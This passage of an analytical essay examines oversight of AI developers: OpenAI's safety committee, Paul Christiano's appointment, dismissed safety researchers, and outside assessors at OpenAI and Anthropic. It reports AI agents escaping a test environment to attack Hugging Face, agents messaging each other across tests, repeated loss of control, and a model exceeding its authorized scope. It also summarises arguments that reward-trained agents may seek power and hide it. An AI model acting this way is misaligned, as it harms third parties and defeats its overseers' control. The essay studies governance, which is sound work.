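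This gap mattered in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Halting a release would not have prevented the attack, because the models were still in testing. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI staff had noticed agents from separate tests exchanging messages as early as May, but it is not publicly known whether anyone told the SSC. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the company's investigation.

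The memorandum has no rule for choosing or dismissing members of the SSC. Under Delaware law, a corporation's board normally creates its own committees and appoints their members, so the Foundation's board can presumably replace a member by majority vote. The campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* counts 11 directors on that board, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. A majority that wanted a more lenient committee could replace its members without changing the SSC's authority. California would have no clear right to advance notice, because the memorandum requires it only for changes to that authority. Delaware's right to notice of "significant changes in corporate governance" might cover replacing the chair, but seems less likely to cover replacing an ordinary member. Lambert and colleagues found that governments did the same after reforming their central banks, by appointing friendlier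 governors.

The Foundation also has a financial interest in the company it oversees. At the time of the restructuring, it held about 26% of OpenAI, worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Journalists asked OpenAI how it would safeguard the Foundation's independence, but it did not respond. Directors have a legal duty to disregard shareholders' profits in safety decisions, which is supposed to address this conflict, but outsiders cannot observe a director's actual reasons.

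Staffing is another weak point. The company must supply the Foundation with the people and resources it reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. This is a strong right on paper, but in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had hired anyone to help it oversee the company, although it had hired people to run its grant programmes. The SSC's members are all part-time directors, so without staff they depend on what the company's teams tell them.

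The agreements do not require the SSC to publish its decisions either. In November 2025, O'Brien asked Kolter whether the committee had ever halted a release or demanded safeguards, and Kolter declined to answer because its proceedings were confidential. Six months later, Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its questions before final review had held up models on other occasions. He also said that nobody had pushed back.

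That testimony is good evidence that the SSC does something, because Kolter gave it under oath and a decorative committee would be unlikely to make two formal requests. But he did not say which models the committee had delayed or for how long. If nobody resisted, the delays were probably acceptable to the leadership, so they do not show what would happen if the committee tried to stop a release on which the company's revenue depended.

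### The appointment of Paul Christiano

On 9 September 2026, seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, the Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the SSC. He has a vote on the Foundation's board but is only a non-voting observer on the company's. (Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining both boards as a director, which the Foundation's own announcement contradicts.)

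Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. When OpenAI appointed him, he was a senior technical adviser at CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards. The OpenAI Foundation says that in his CAISI role he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all evaluations of models. The recusal deals with an obvious conflict of interest, but it also means that the government loses one of its experts on testing AI models to OpenAI.

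The Foundation gave two reasons for choosing him. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, stressed his technical judgement and his experience of safety and standards in government. The announcement also presented it as an advantage that he takes seriously the possibility that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. So by OpenAI's own account, he was chosen partly for expertise, which a leadership might want for purely selfish reasons, and partly for disagreement.

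In a statement published the same day, Christiano explained why he thinks people could lose control of AI soon. He expects that AI systems may be able to do all AI research within several months to several years. Each improvement would then produce more and better automated researchers, which would make further improvements. He argues that within six months of full automation, the field could make more progress in algorithms than it has made in almost a decade. Developers also train AI agents to obtain as much reward as possible, which could lead the agents to seek power and conceal what they are doing. He thinks recent incidents show that this danger is no longer only theoretical.

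He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. These figures imply that he expects the annual risk to rise, because a constant 4% a year would add up to only about 11.5% over three years. Reaching 15% would require a risk of about 6% in each of the second and third years. He warned that the numbers express his beliefs and do not come from a precise model.

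Christiano wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and that doing so would take domestic and international coordination. He joined because he believes OpenAI could still reduce the risk significantly, by slowing development if necessary. He also wrote that his decision to join should not be read as endorsing or criticising OpenAI's safety practices, and asked the world to judge every developer by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

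### Whether the appointment gives outsiders grounds for trust

Christiano clearly disagrees with the way the industry is going, and he had written about the risk before his position existed. In *My views on "doom"*, a blog post from April 2023, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. It is less clear how far he disagrees with the people who appointed him. In his statement he praised a recent essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and said that the other members of the SSC and the leadership took the issues seriously. OpenAI's leaders may share his forecasts and disagree only about how to respond, or they may not disagree with him much at all. He does not say what level of risk he would accept, so his estimates are a poor guide to which releases he would refuse.

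Christiano's appointment is limited as a commitment because he has only one vote on the SSC, which probably has five members including him. An outsider therefore cannot treat the committee's power to halt a release as Christiano's. Suppose the SSC decides by majority and he wants to halt a doubtful release. If each of the other four members independently has a 30% chance of agreeing with him, his vote decides the outcome 26% of the time. If the other four always vote together, his vote never decides it. He might still persuade them, and he probably knows more about loss of control than most of them do.

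He also has no known protection against removal. The main deterrent would be the scandal, which would be larger because of his public standing. If he left the SSC over a disagreement, newspapers would report it, and two attorneys general would want to know why. This probably protects him in ordinary disputes, but it might not in a dispute over a model worth tens of billions of dollars.

Outsiders have so far learned little from his appointment, because the SSC's proceedings are confidential and no rule requires it to publish how each member voted. They do not know which releases he approved. They would learn much more if the SSC published individual votes, as the Bank of England does.

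Whether the appointment was a signal of good intentions depends on how much choice OpenAI had. The agreements with the attorneys general required a second director who served only on the Foundation's board within a year, and *OpenAI Report Card* notes that Christiano's appointment met this requirement about six weeks before the deadline. The site's view is that it looked like a public relations move during an uproar over safety. (California's text actually speaks of a "current" director, which, read literally, would mean taking an existing director off the company's board. Delaware's version requires only two directors who do not sit on it, and even this critical site treats the condition as met.)

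The deadline explains why OpenAI appointed somebody, but not why it chose a person who would publish a statement saying that the company was not on track. A retired executive with no opinions about AI would have satisfied the attorneys general equally well. The choice of Christiano is therefore some evidence of sincerity, but weaker evidence than it would have been a year earlier. After the attack on Hugging Face, even leaders who cared only about their reputation had good reason to want a respected critic. The separating condition depends on how often he would object and how often his objection would bind, and outsiders can only guess at both.

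### What has happened since

OpenAI announced the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days before the Foundation appointed Christiano (*Safety overview*, 2026). Two days earlier, OpenAI had said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was its first to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI had promised to update its framework before any model reached that level, and had not yet done so.

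Later that month OpenAI became more cautious. On 28 September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring developers to set out a structured safety argument before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. The same day, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

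OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is only weak evidence that Christiano, who had joined the committee less than three weeks earlier, had real influence. When the company described the decision in November, it mentioned the SSC only as a general overseer and did not attribute the decision to the committee or to him. It had also begun to hold back before he joined, pausing some of its training and testing in August. Suppose there was an 80% chance that OpenAI would shelve the model if Christiano had real influence, and a 60% chance if he had none. An outsider who thought these two possibilities equally likely beforehand should raise the probability that he has influence from 50% to only 57%. The leadership may also have withdrawn the model because they expected him to object, in which case there would be no objection to report. The clearest evidence that the committee has ever delayed a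 model remains Kolter's testimony, from four months before Christiano joined.

On 16 November, California sued both the Foundation and the company. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. It also says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the attack on Hugging Face the predictable result of a culture that puts growth first, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. He had subpoenaed the company in September, and his office says that OpenAI still has not answered detailed questions. The state wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from practices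 the state considers unlawful.

OpenAI disputes this account. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), company spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that since the attack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. He added that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

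The lawsuit concerns the testing of unreleased models, where the SSC's authority is least clear, and includes accusations against the Foundation, whose board the committee belongs to. An outside body with its own powers evidently thought the Foundation's oversight was insufficient. But the suit does not prove that the committee's members were lenient, because they could have been strict about releases and still known too little about what happened in the laboratory.

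The complaint also quotes Christiano's sentence about a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI in the very near term, but attributes it to current and former employees without naming him. OpenAI had given a board seat to a critic, and two months later the state used his words against it. This is a drawback of appointing somebody who speaks openly, and a leadership that cared only about appearances might have preferred a quieter candidate. However, the next appointee may learn to be more guarded, which would make it harder for outsiders to check what they believe.

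A future dispute might end differently from the one in 2023, because employees may not side with the leadership. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the SSC from Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, mentions that 394 employees signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". If the committee halted a major release now, it might have some of the employee support that the directors lacked when they removed Altman. But signing a petition is much easier than giving up money, and many signatories presumably hold shares in the company.

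### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI, gave its outside overseers the power to choose some of its directors, but not to rule on releases. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the company describes five trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove part of the board. The number of directors they could elect was to grow in stages from one in five to a majority, as time passed and the company raised money.

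Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. This is a stronger safeguard than anything in OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general, because the people the trustees oversee picked only the first group. The leadership still has some influence, since trustees whom the board selected may well choose successors who think as they do.

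Most changes to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust need the consent of the trustees and either the board or the shareholders. But a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic calls this a failsafe for an experimental arrangement, and the required supermajority increases as the trust gains power. The announcement did not give the percentages. Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety practices, argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust Is Powerless* (2024) that without them outsiders could not tell how much the trust could do. Shareholders could override the trustees much more easily with a threshold of 60% than with one of 90%, particularly if a few allied investors held most of the votes.

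Outsiders know little about how far the trustees' views differ from the leadership's. The first five trustees included the heads of two global health charities and of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They had reputations for competence and public service, but most had not said publicly which AI models they would hold back. Christiano, the trustee with the most detailed record on loss of control, left in April 2024 for a post in the US government. He has served as an overseer at two competing developers, perhaps because so few people have technical knowledge, are known to be concerned about catastrophe and are trusted by the companies.

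The first directors the trustees elected were Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent, in 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Both have run large companies, but neither was known as a critic of AI developers. The trustees may have had private reasons to expect them to be firm. On the public record, though, the trustees seem to have been looking more for capable, independent directors than for dissenters.

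The trust also resembles the OpenAI board of 2023 in one respect. Trustees who object to a release cannot stop it themselves. They would have to persuade their directors to act or replace them, and the directors would need enough votes to overrule or dismiss the chief executive. The model could be on sale long before then. If employees and investors supported the chief executive, even a formal majority might not be enough. OpenAI's committee has more useful power over individual releases, whereas Anthropic's trustees have more control over who joins them. A developer could combine the two by giving a body that chooses its own members the right to halt a release.

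### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. An Associated Press report from that month, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, describes its main elements as internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

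OpenAI already had a board committee, the SSC, so committing to have one may require little change there. A company without one would have to create it, but could fill it with directors who agree with the chief executive. Because all six companies signed the same document, outsiders would have to look at whom each appointed and what its committee was allowed to stop.

The external auditor may be more valuable, because it can check facts that a board committee keeps confidential. In November OpenAI named four outside organisations that will assess its models and safeguards, and linked this work to the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Their announced tasks concern the models' behaviour and the company's monitoring. To learn whether a safety committee has real power, outsiders would also need an auditor to check which releases the committee questioned,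 what it saw at the time, and whether the models it stopped stayed on hold.

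## Safety staff and outside assessors inside AI developers

A developer's own safety researchers see far more than its directors do. They run the tests and talk every day to the engineers who built the model, while a director reads a summary that several managers may have edited. If a worrying result has to go through three managers who each pass it on 70% of the time, the board will hear of it about 34% of the time.

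But a safety lead depends on the leadership much more than a director does. Her manager can usually dismiss her the same day, and the leadership decides how many people she can hire and how much computing power her team gets. She probably owns shares too, so she may gain from an early release.

### The Superalignment team

OpenAI's Superalignment team shows how much control of resources matters. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023 and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Less than a year later, the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left and OpenAI had dissolved it.

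Leike criticized OpenAI's general priorities rather than any one release. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes posts in which he wrote that OpenAI should spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, including their security and effects on society. He did not think the company was on course to do so. His team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed. Altman and Brockman answered that OpenAI had to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes, and that it would accept later releases if models took longer to meet its safety standard.

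Leike also claimed that OpenAI had not kept its promise on computing power, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. He gave no figure for what the team had received, so outsiders could not tell how far short OpenAI had fallen. In August 2024, Altman reaffirmed a pledge of at least 20% of the company's computing resources, but now for safety measures in general. This may be a larger amount, because the original promise was 20% of what OpenAI had in 2023. If the company's computing power doubled every year, that fixed amount would be 5% of the total after two years. But the new pledge is much harder to check, because a company could count the filters that screen every chatbot conversation as a safety measure, although they do nothing for research on controlling future models.

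The departures also affected who was left to advise the board. Observer's *Inside OpenAI's 9-Person Safety Committee Led by All-Powerful Sam Altman* (2024) reports that the technical staff on the first Safety and Security Committee had all supported Altman during his brief removal. Two had resigned in protest and come back, and the other three had signed the letter threatening to leave. Sarah Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell, told Observer that everyone left at the company was speaking with Altman's voice. The signatures are weak evidence for this because more than 90% of employees signed the letter, but the two resignations are stronger evidence.

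### What a resignation proves, and when

Leike's departure is good evidence that he disagreed with OpenAI's leadership, although he gave up less than he might have because he soon joined Anthropic. But by the time his departure provided this evidence, he could no longer restrain the company.

A resignation can still help outsiders reinterpret a reviewer's past approvals. In the earlier example, outsiders who did not know whether a reviewer was strict or friendly thought a model she had approved was 88% likely to be safe. Suppose she later resigns over a different safety issue, and strict reviewers are ten times as likely to do this as friendly ones. The probability that the earlier model is safe then rises to about 96%, though she will no longer review new models.

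A resignation also changes what outsiders should think of the people who stay. Suppose half of a team of 100 are strict, and after a dispute 40% of the strict members leave but only 10% of the others do. Of the 75 who remain, 30 are strict, so the strict share has fallen from 50% to 40%. It will fall further if the leadership then hires replacements who are easier to work with. A safety official aware of this may decide to stay and keep quiet, and she may be right to, but outsiders will struggle to tell her from an ally of the leadership.

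Exit terms can suppress even this late evidence. OpenAI used to have clauses that required employees to stay silent and allowed the company to take back stock options it had already granted. The Decoder reports that Altman said the company removed them in May 2024. While such clauses are in force, outsiders can infer little from a departing employee's silence.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR during an investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, and Balesni had worked on the same investigation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, conducted it with Redwood Research, another non-profit. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments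 that a model is safe enough to train or use.

On 8 October, Korbak and colleagues published a letter to the SSC and two other oversight groups. They wrote that they had acted within the company's working norms, and that the way OpenAI dismissed them had made their former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outsiders. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors and to set out clearly how employees may work with them. They also asked it to preserve monitorability, meaning people's ability to follow what a model is doing, chiefly by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts.

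OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* prints in full. They said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns and said OpenAI remained committed to embedding outside assessors. The company also told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

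The two sides agree on some of the facts. Wang accepts that she opened a sensitive email in an executive's inbox, but says that OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, that she had asked the IT department to remove it, and that she told the executive about the email within minutes. Korbak and Balesni accept that they communicated a great deal with outside organisations, but say that this was their job. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that the company told him he was fired for communicating with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings about monitorability.

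The dispute is mainly about what the rules allowed and whether OpenAI applied them equally. Outsiders haven't seen the policies in force that summer or the findings of the company's investigation. They don't know what information Korbak and Balesni passed on, or whether colleagues who did the same kept their jobs. The researchers wrote in their letter that the company was still working out its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, so they may have broken no clear rule or misjudged an unclear one.

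The SSC could easily check some of this. According to the letter, Balesni discussed his monitorability work with board members and senior executives, who supported it, and the committee could ask them. The committee does not appear to have replied publicly or opened an inquiry. The only answers came from the company, whose decision was criticized in the letter.

The researchers' fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals to break with METR has not come true. In a three-week exercise, one METR employee and one Redwood employee found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, according to a 22 October report in METR's list of publications, *Updates*. In November, OpenAI named METR as one of its embedded assessors. This counts against the harshest reading of the dismissals, but it doesn't show why OpenAI dismissed these three people.

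### How an unexplained dismissal does harm

Public statements cannot settle the question, because each side would probably say the same thing whichever account were true. A company would deny punishing dissent whether it had done so or had found a real breach, and researchers might claim innocence even if they had leaked secrets. Balesni invited OpenAI to write to the three with any specific concerns. That is slightly more informative, because the invitation would be risky for someone with a lot to hide. OpenAI answered that it normally keeps employment matters private and that a back and forth would not resolve anything.

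If OpenAI's account is true, the dismissals may have protected outside assessment, because a company that cannot trust its staff with secrets will show outsiders less. But the other employees cannot verify that account either. They know that three colleagues who worked on safety lost their jobs, and that at least two of them were in close contact with outsiders. An employee deciding whether to tell an assessor about a problem has to rely on those facts.

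Suppose there is a 25% chance that a researcher knows of a serious problem. If she trusts the company and would tell an outside assessor about a problem 80% of the time, an assessor who hears nothing from her can lower his estimate to about 6%. If she fears for her job and would speak up only 30% of the time, he can lower it only to about 19%. Her fear removes most of the reassurance he could have gotten from talking to her, even if OpenAI dismissed her colleagues for good reason.

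The SSC could commission an independent investigator to read the company's file, with the three researchers' consent, and publish only whether the evidence supported the dismissals. This could repair some of the damage without revealing trade secrets.

### What whistleblower law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, enacted in September 2025, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting certain dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone with authority over them inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

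The protection applies only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act. Most disagreements between a cautious official and her leadership are matters of judgement, such as whether an ambiguous test result justifies another month of work. A safety lead who loses such an argument and makes her disagreement public would probably not be protected.

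Whether the act applies also depends on its list of recipients. METR is a private organisation, so telling it about a danger does not count as telling an authority. If Korbak's account is right, the act does not cover the reason the company gave him. It might cover his earlier warnings to his managers, but only if they described a specific enough danger.

A lawsuit could also give outsiders information, because a court can make a company produce documents and answer questions under oath. In Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, the SSC chair testified about delayed models.

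### The assessors OpenAI let in

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside the company with access to internal material. The role is meant to combine an employee's closeness to the evidence with a director's independence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed such assessors on 12 September 2026, and Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would also give them "employee-like access".

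On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Three are research groups that test AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and the fourth, Goodfire, specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The table sets out the terms, taken mainly from the announcements quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, thezvi.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Access | What it may publish |
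|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | Two reports, after OpenAI's redactions |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model saved during training, and records of its behaviour | Findings, after OpenAI's redactions |
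| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; selected models, test results and approved staff | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings; OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

This is more than outsiders used to get. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that METR, Apollo and others received early versions of its o3 model and the final candidates for release to test (*Indicator Survey Responses 02*, 2025). Such tests show what a model can do, but not how the company trained it or what the model did inside the company before release. Apollo will now examine whether training gave models a reason to subvert their developers, and whether any of them tried to during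 internal use, which is when the attack on Hugging Face happened.

The terms restrict Apollo's access to employees. Apollo may speak only to people on an approved list, and if anyone else approaches its team, it must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Suppose 10 of 50 employees know about a problem. An assessor who interviews five of the 50 at random has a 69% chance of meeting at least one of them. If the company picks the five, it can reduce that chance to zero. The company would also learn of an unlisted employee's attempt to report something quietly before the conversation took place.

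Still, a fixed procedure has some merit. The dismissed researchers had asked for clear rules on working with outsiders, and an employee who follows this procedure would be hard to accuse of leaking.

Apollo has negotiated some protection for its reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo may not publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

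The right to report a refusal is useful because a refusal to confirm a statement can be evidence that the statement is damaging. Suppose a quarter of the statements that Apollo wants to publish are damaging, and OpenAI would refuse to confirm 80% of those but only 20% of the harmless ones. A reader who learns of a refusal should then put the probability that the statement was damaging at 57%. This gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse too often. But if OpenAI refused to confirm 80% of both kinds, citing trade secrets, the probability would stay at 25% after a refusal.

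### Whether this is employee-like access

The critics' main complaint is that the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages on Slack. Korbak called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to quietly abandon. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI in many cases approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. (The magazine's publisher has sued OpenAI, as the article discloses.)

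The thezvi newsletter is more favourable, calling the four a good choice, but agrees that their access is nothing like an employee's. It adds that none of the assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. This is the most serious omission for judging how much power the company's safety officials have. An assessor could find that a model behaves well without learning whether the SSC saw the evidence in time to act on it.

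OpenAI replied that there are no agreed standards for embedded assessments yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims.

Both sides have a point, because "employee-like" and "deep" describe different kinds of access. An employee has broad access and can pursue any suspicion, whereas OpenAI's assessors have detailed access to material that OpenAI has agreed is relevant. The assessors' access is good for testing a claim the company has already made, but is much less likely to uncover a problem nobody thought to put in the contract. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's task was narrower than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour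 METR had proposed in October.

OpenAI soon began to narrow Altman's promise. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* reports that in late September the company published principles for outside assessment, which called for agreed questions and for access proportionate to them, subject to legal, security and intellectual property limits. Nothing legally stopped OpenAI from reinterpreting what Altman had said, but because he had promised more than cooperation, critics could quote his exact words back to him.

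Time can limit an assessor as much as access does. The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI. Mother Jones reports that the team had so much material to review that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement it considered much worse than a human researcher's. An assessor with an employee's access for a week might find less than one with narrow access for four months.

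### METR's access at Anthropic

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closer to what both companies had promised. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms announced on 15 October. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can dispute these redactions publicly without revealing what they cover.

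Because practices are included, METR can ask whether Anthropic does what its policies require. Anthropic has also encouraged its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. An engineer who mentions a worry to a METR researcher over lunch is doing what Anthropic has encouraged. At OpenAI, the assessor would first have to report her unless she was on the approved list.

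Anthropic is setting up three tiers of outside assessors, and METR is the only organisation in the highest. Assessors in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. This tier includes SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the company's assessment of biological and chemical weapons risks.

These terms took some negotiation. Amodei had written in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over publication, according to people familiar with the talks quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

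METR's 5 November report shows how much redaction can matter even when a company cooperates. METR had studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff since August, under a separate arrangement that predates the embedded programme. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR said Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful.

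Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster, which would have increased the risk METR was studying. His argument is reasonable and would apply to almost any detailed evidence about how an AI company makes progress. Readers therefore have to trust METR on much of its conclusion.

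METR's assessment is still more credible than Anthropic's alone, because METR made two corrections that outsiders without its access could not have made. It gave very little weight to informal staff polls in which employees claimed to be working up to 12 times faster. It also arrived at a higher figure than the 1.7 times Anthropic had published with an earlier model, because it could include unreleased models.

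It is too early to say how well the embedded arrangement works. By late November, METR's list of publications included reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, but nothing described as an embedded assessment. So far, Anthropic's terms are better, but neither company's programme has produced a finding that seriously hurt the company.

Google DeepMind and Meta have also let outsiders examine non-public information. According to the law firm Neal & Leroy (2026), METR assessed the risk of losing control of models at both companies, and at Anthropic and OpenAI, in early 2026. METR gave the companies private reports and published a general one. A private report may persuade leaders who want to hear the truth, but it does nothing to reassure outsiders who doubt that the leaders want to hear it.

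### Whom the assessors depend on

An assessor can also have reasons to please the company. According to its *Featured Research*, METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, although developers give it access and free use of their models. It raised commitments of about $71 million from donors in the six months to August 2026, so losing one developer's goodwill would not threaten its finances. But only the developers can give it that access. An assessor who expects to come back may soften a finding, much as a safety official might to keep her job.

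The thezvi newsletter cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But OpenAI's researchers are still the main audience for its work, so it looks more like a contractor than an inspector.

The field is also so small that assessors often know the people they assess. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo, which is now assessing the company that dismissed him. METR began as part of Christiano's Alignment Research Center. These ties may help the assessors and the company understand each other, but they also mean that endorsements from METR and Christiano would not be fully independent of each other.

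The conflict rules discussed in October dealt mainly with the companies' worry that assessors might carry secrets to competitors. The Indian Express reports that the proposals included having employees watch the assessors at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Having employees watch would make confidential interviews almost impossible. Limiting assessors to one company would protect secrets, but it would also make them more dependent on that company and leave them nothing to compare it with.

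Neither rule changes who chooses the assessors. Anthropic invited METR in, and compares the arrangement to bank regulators' practice of placing inspectors permanently in the largest banks. But those inspectors work for a public authority, and a bank that dislikes their findings cannot replace them.

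## Safety officials in government AI bodies

A developer cannot replace a government inspector whose findings it dislikes, but the inspector's superiors often can. The leadership of a government AI body is the ministers or president who choose its head. Like the developer, they may want a model released early, for example to stay ahead of another country.

Politicians have to convince more than one audience, so the safety official they appoint may be either tougher on AI companies than they are or friendlier. Voters may want an official who is hard on the companies, while the companies will share unreleased models more readily with someone they trust to keep secrets. A government that voters consider too friendly to the industry might appoint a critic of it, and one that the industry considers hostile might appoint an investor.

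### When an official outlasts the government

An election can change how far an official disagrees with her leadership without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a government would delay a doubtful model by four months and appoints an official who would delay it by five. If the next government would delay it by only one, the divergence rises from one month to four. In the simple delegation model, a leadership that decides without delegating has a loss of 9. Delegating to this official reduces the first government's loss to 1 but raises the second's to 16.

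The second government therefore has a reason to remove or ignore her. Her presence reveals nothing about its intentions, because it did not choose her. If she has real power, its decision to keep her would reveal more.

A fixed term would let a safety official keep restraining a new government. But if that government won the election by promising faster progress, voters could fairly object to an official who obstructs it. This makes the kind of trustee Majone describes harder to defend in a government than in a company.

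### Ian Hogarth and the British taskforce

In April 2023, the technology investor Ian Hogarth published an essay in the Financial Times that urged governments to slow the race towards "God-like AI". Two months later, the British government made him chair of a new taskforce on the most capable models. It started with £100 million and reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. In September it became the Frontier AI Taskforce, and Christiano joined its advisory board.

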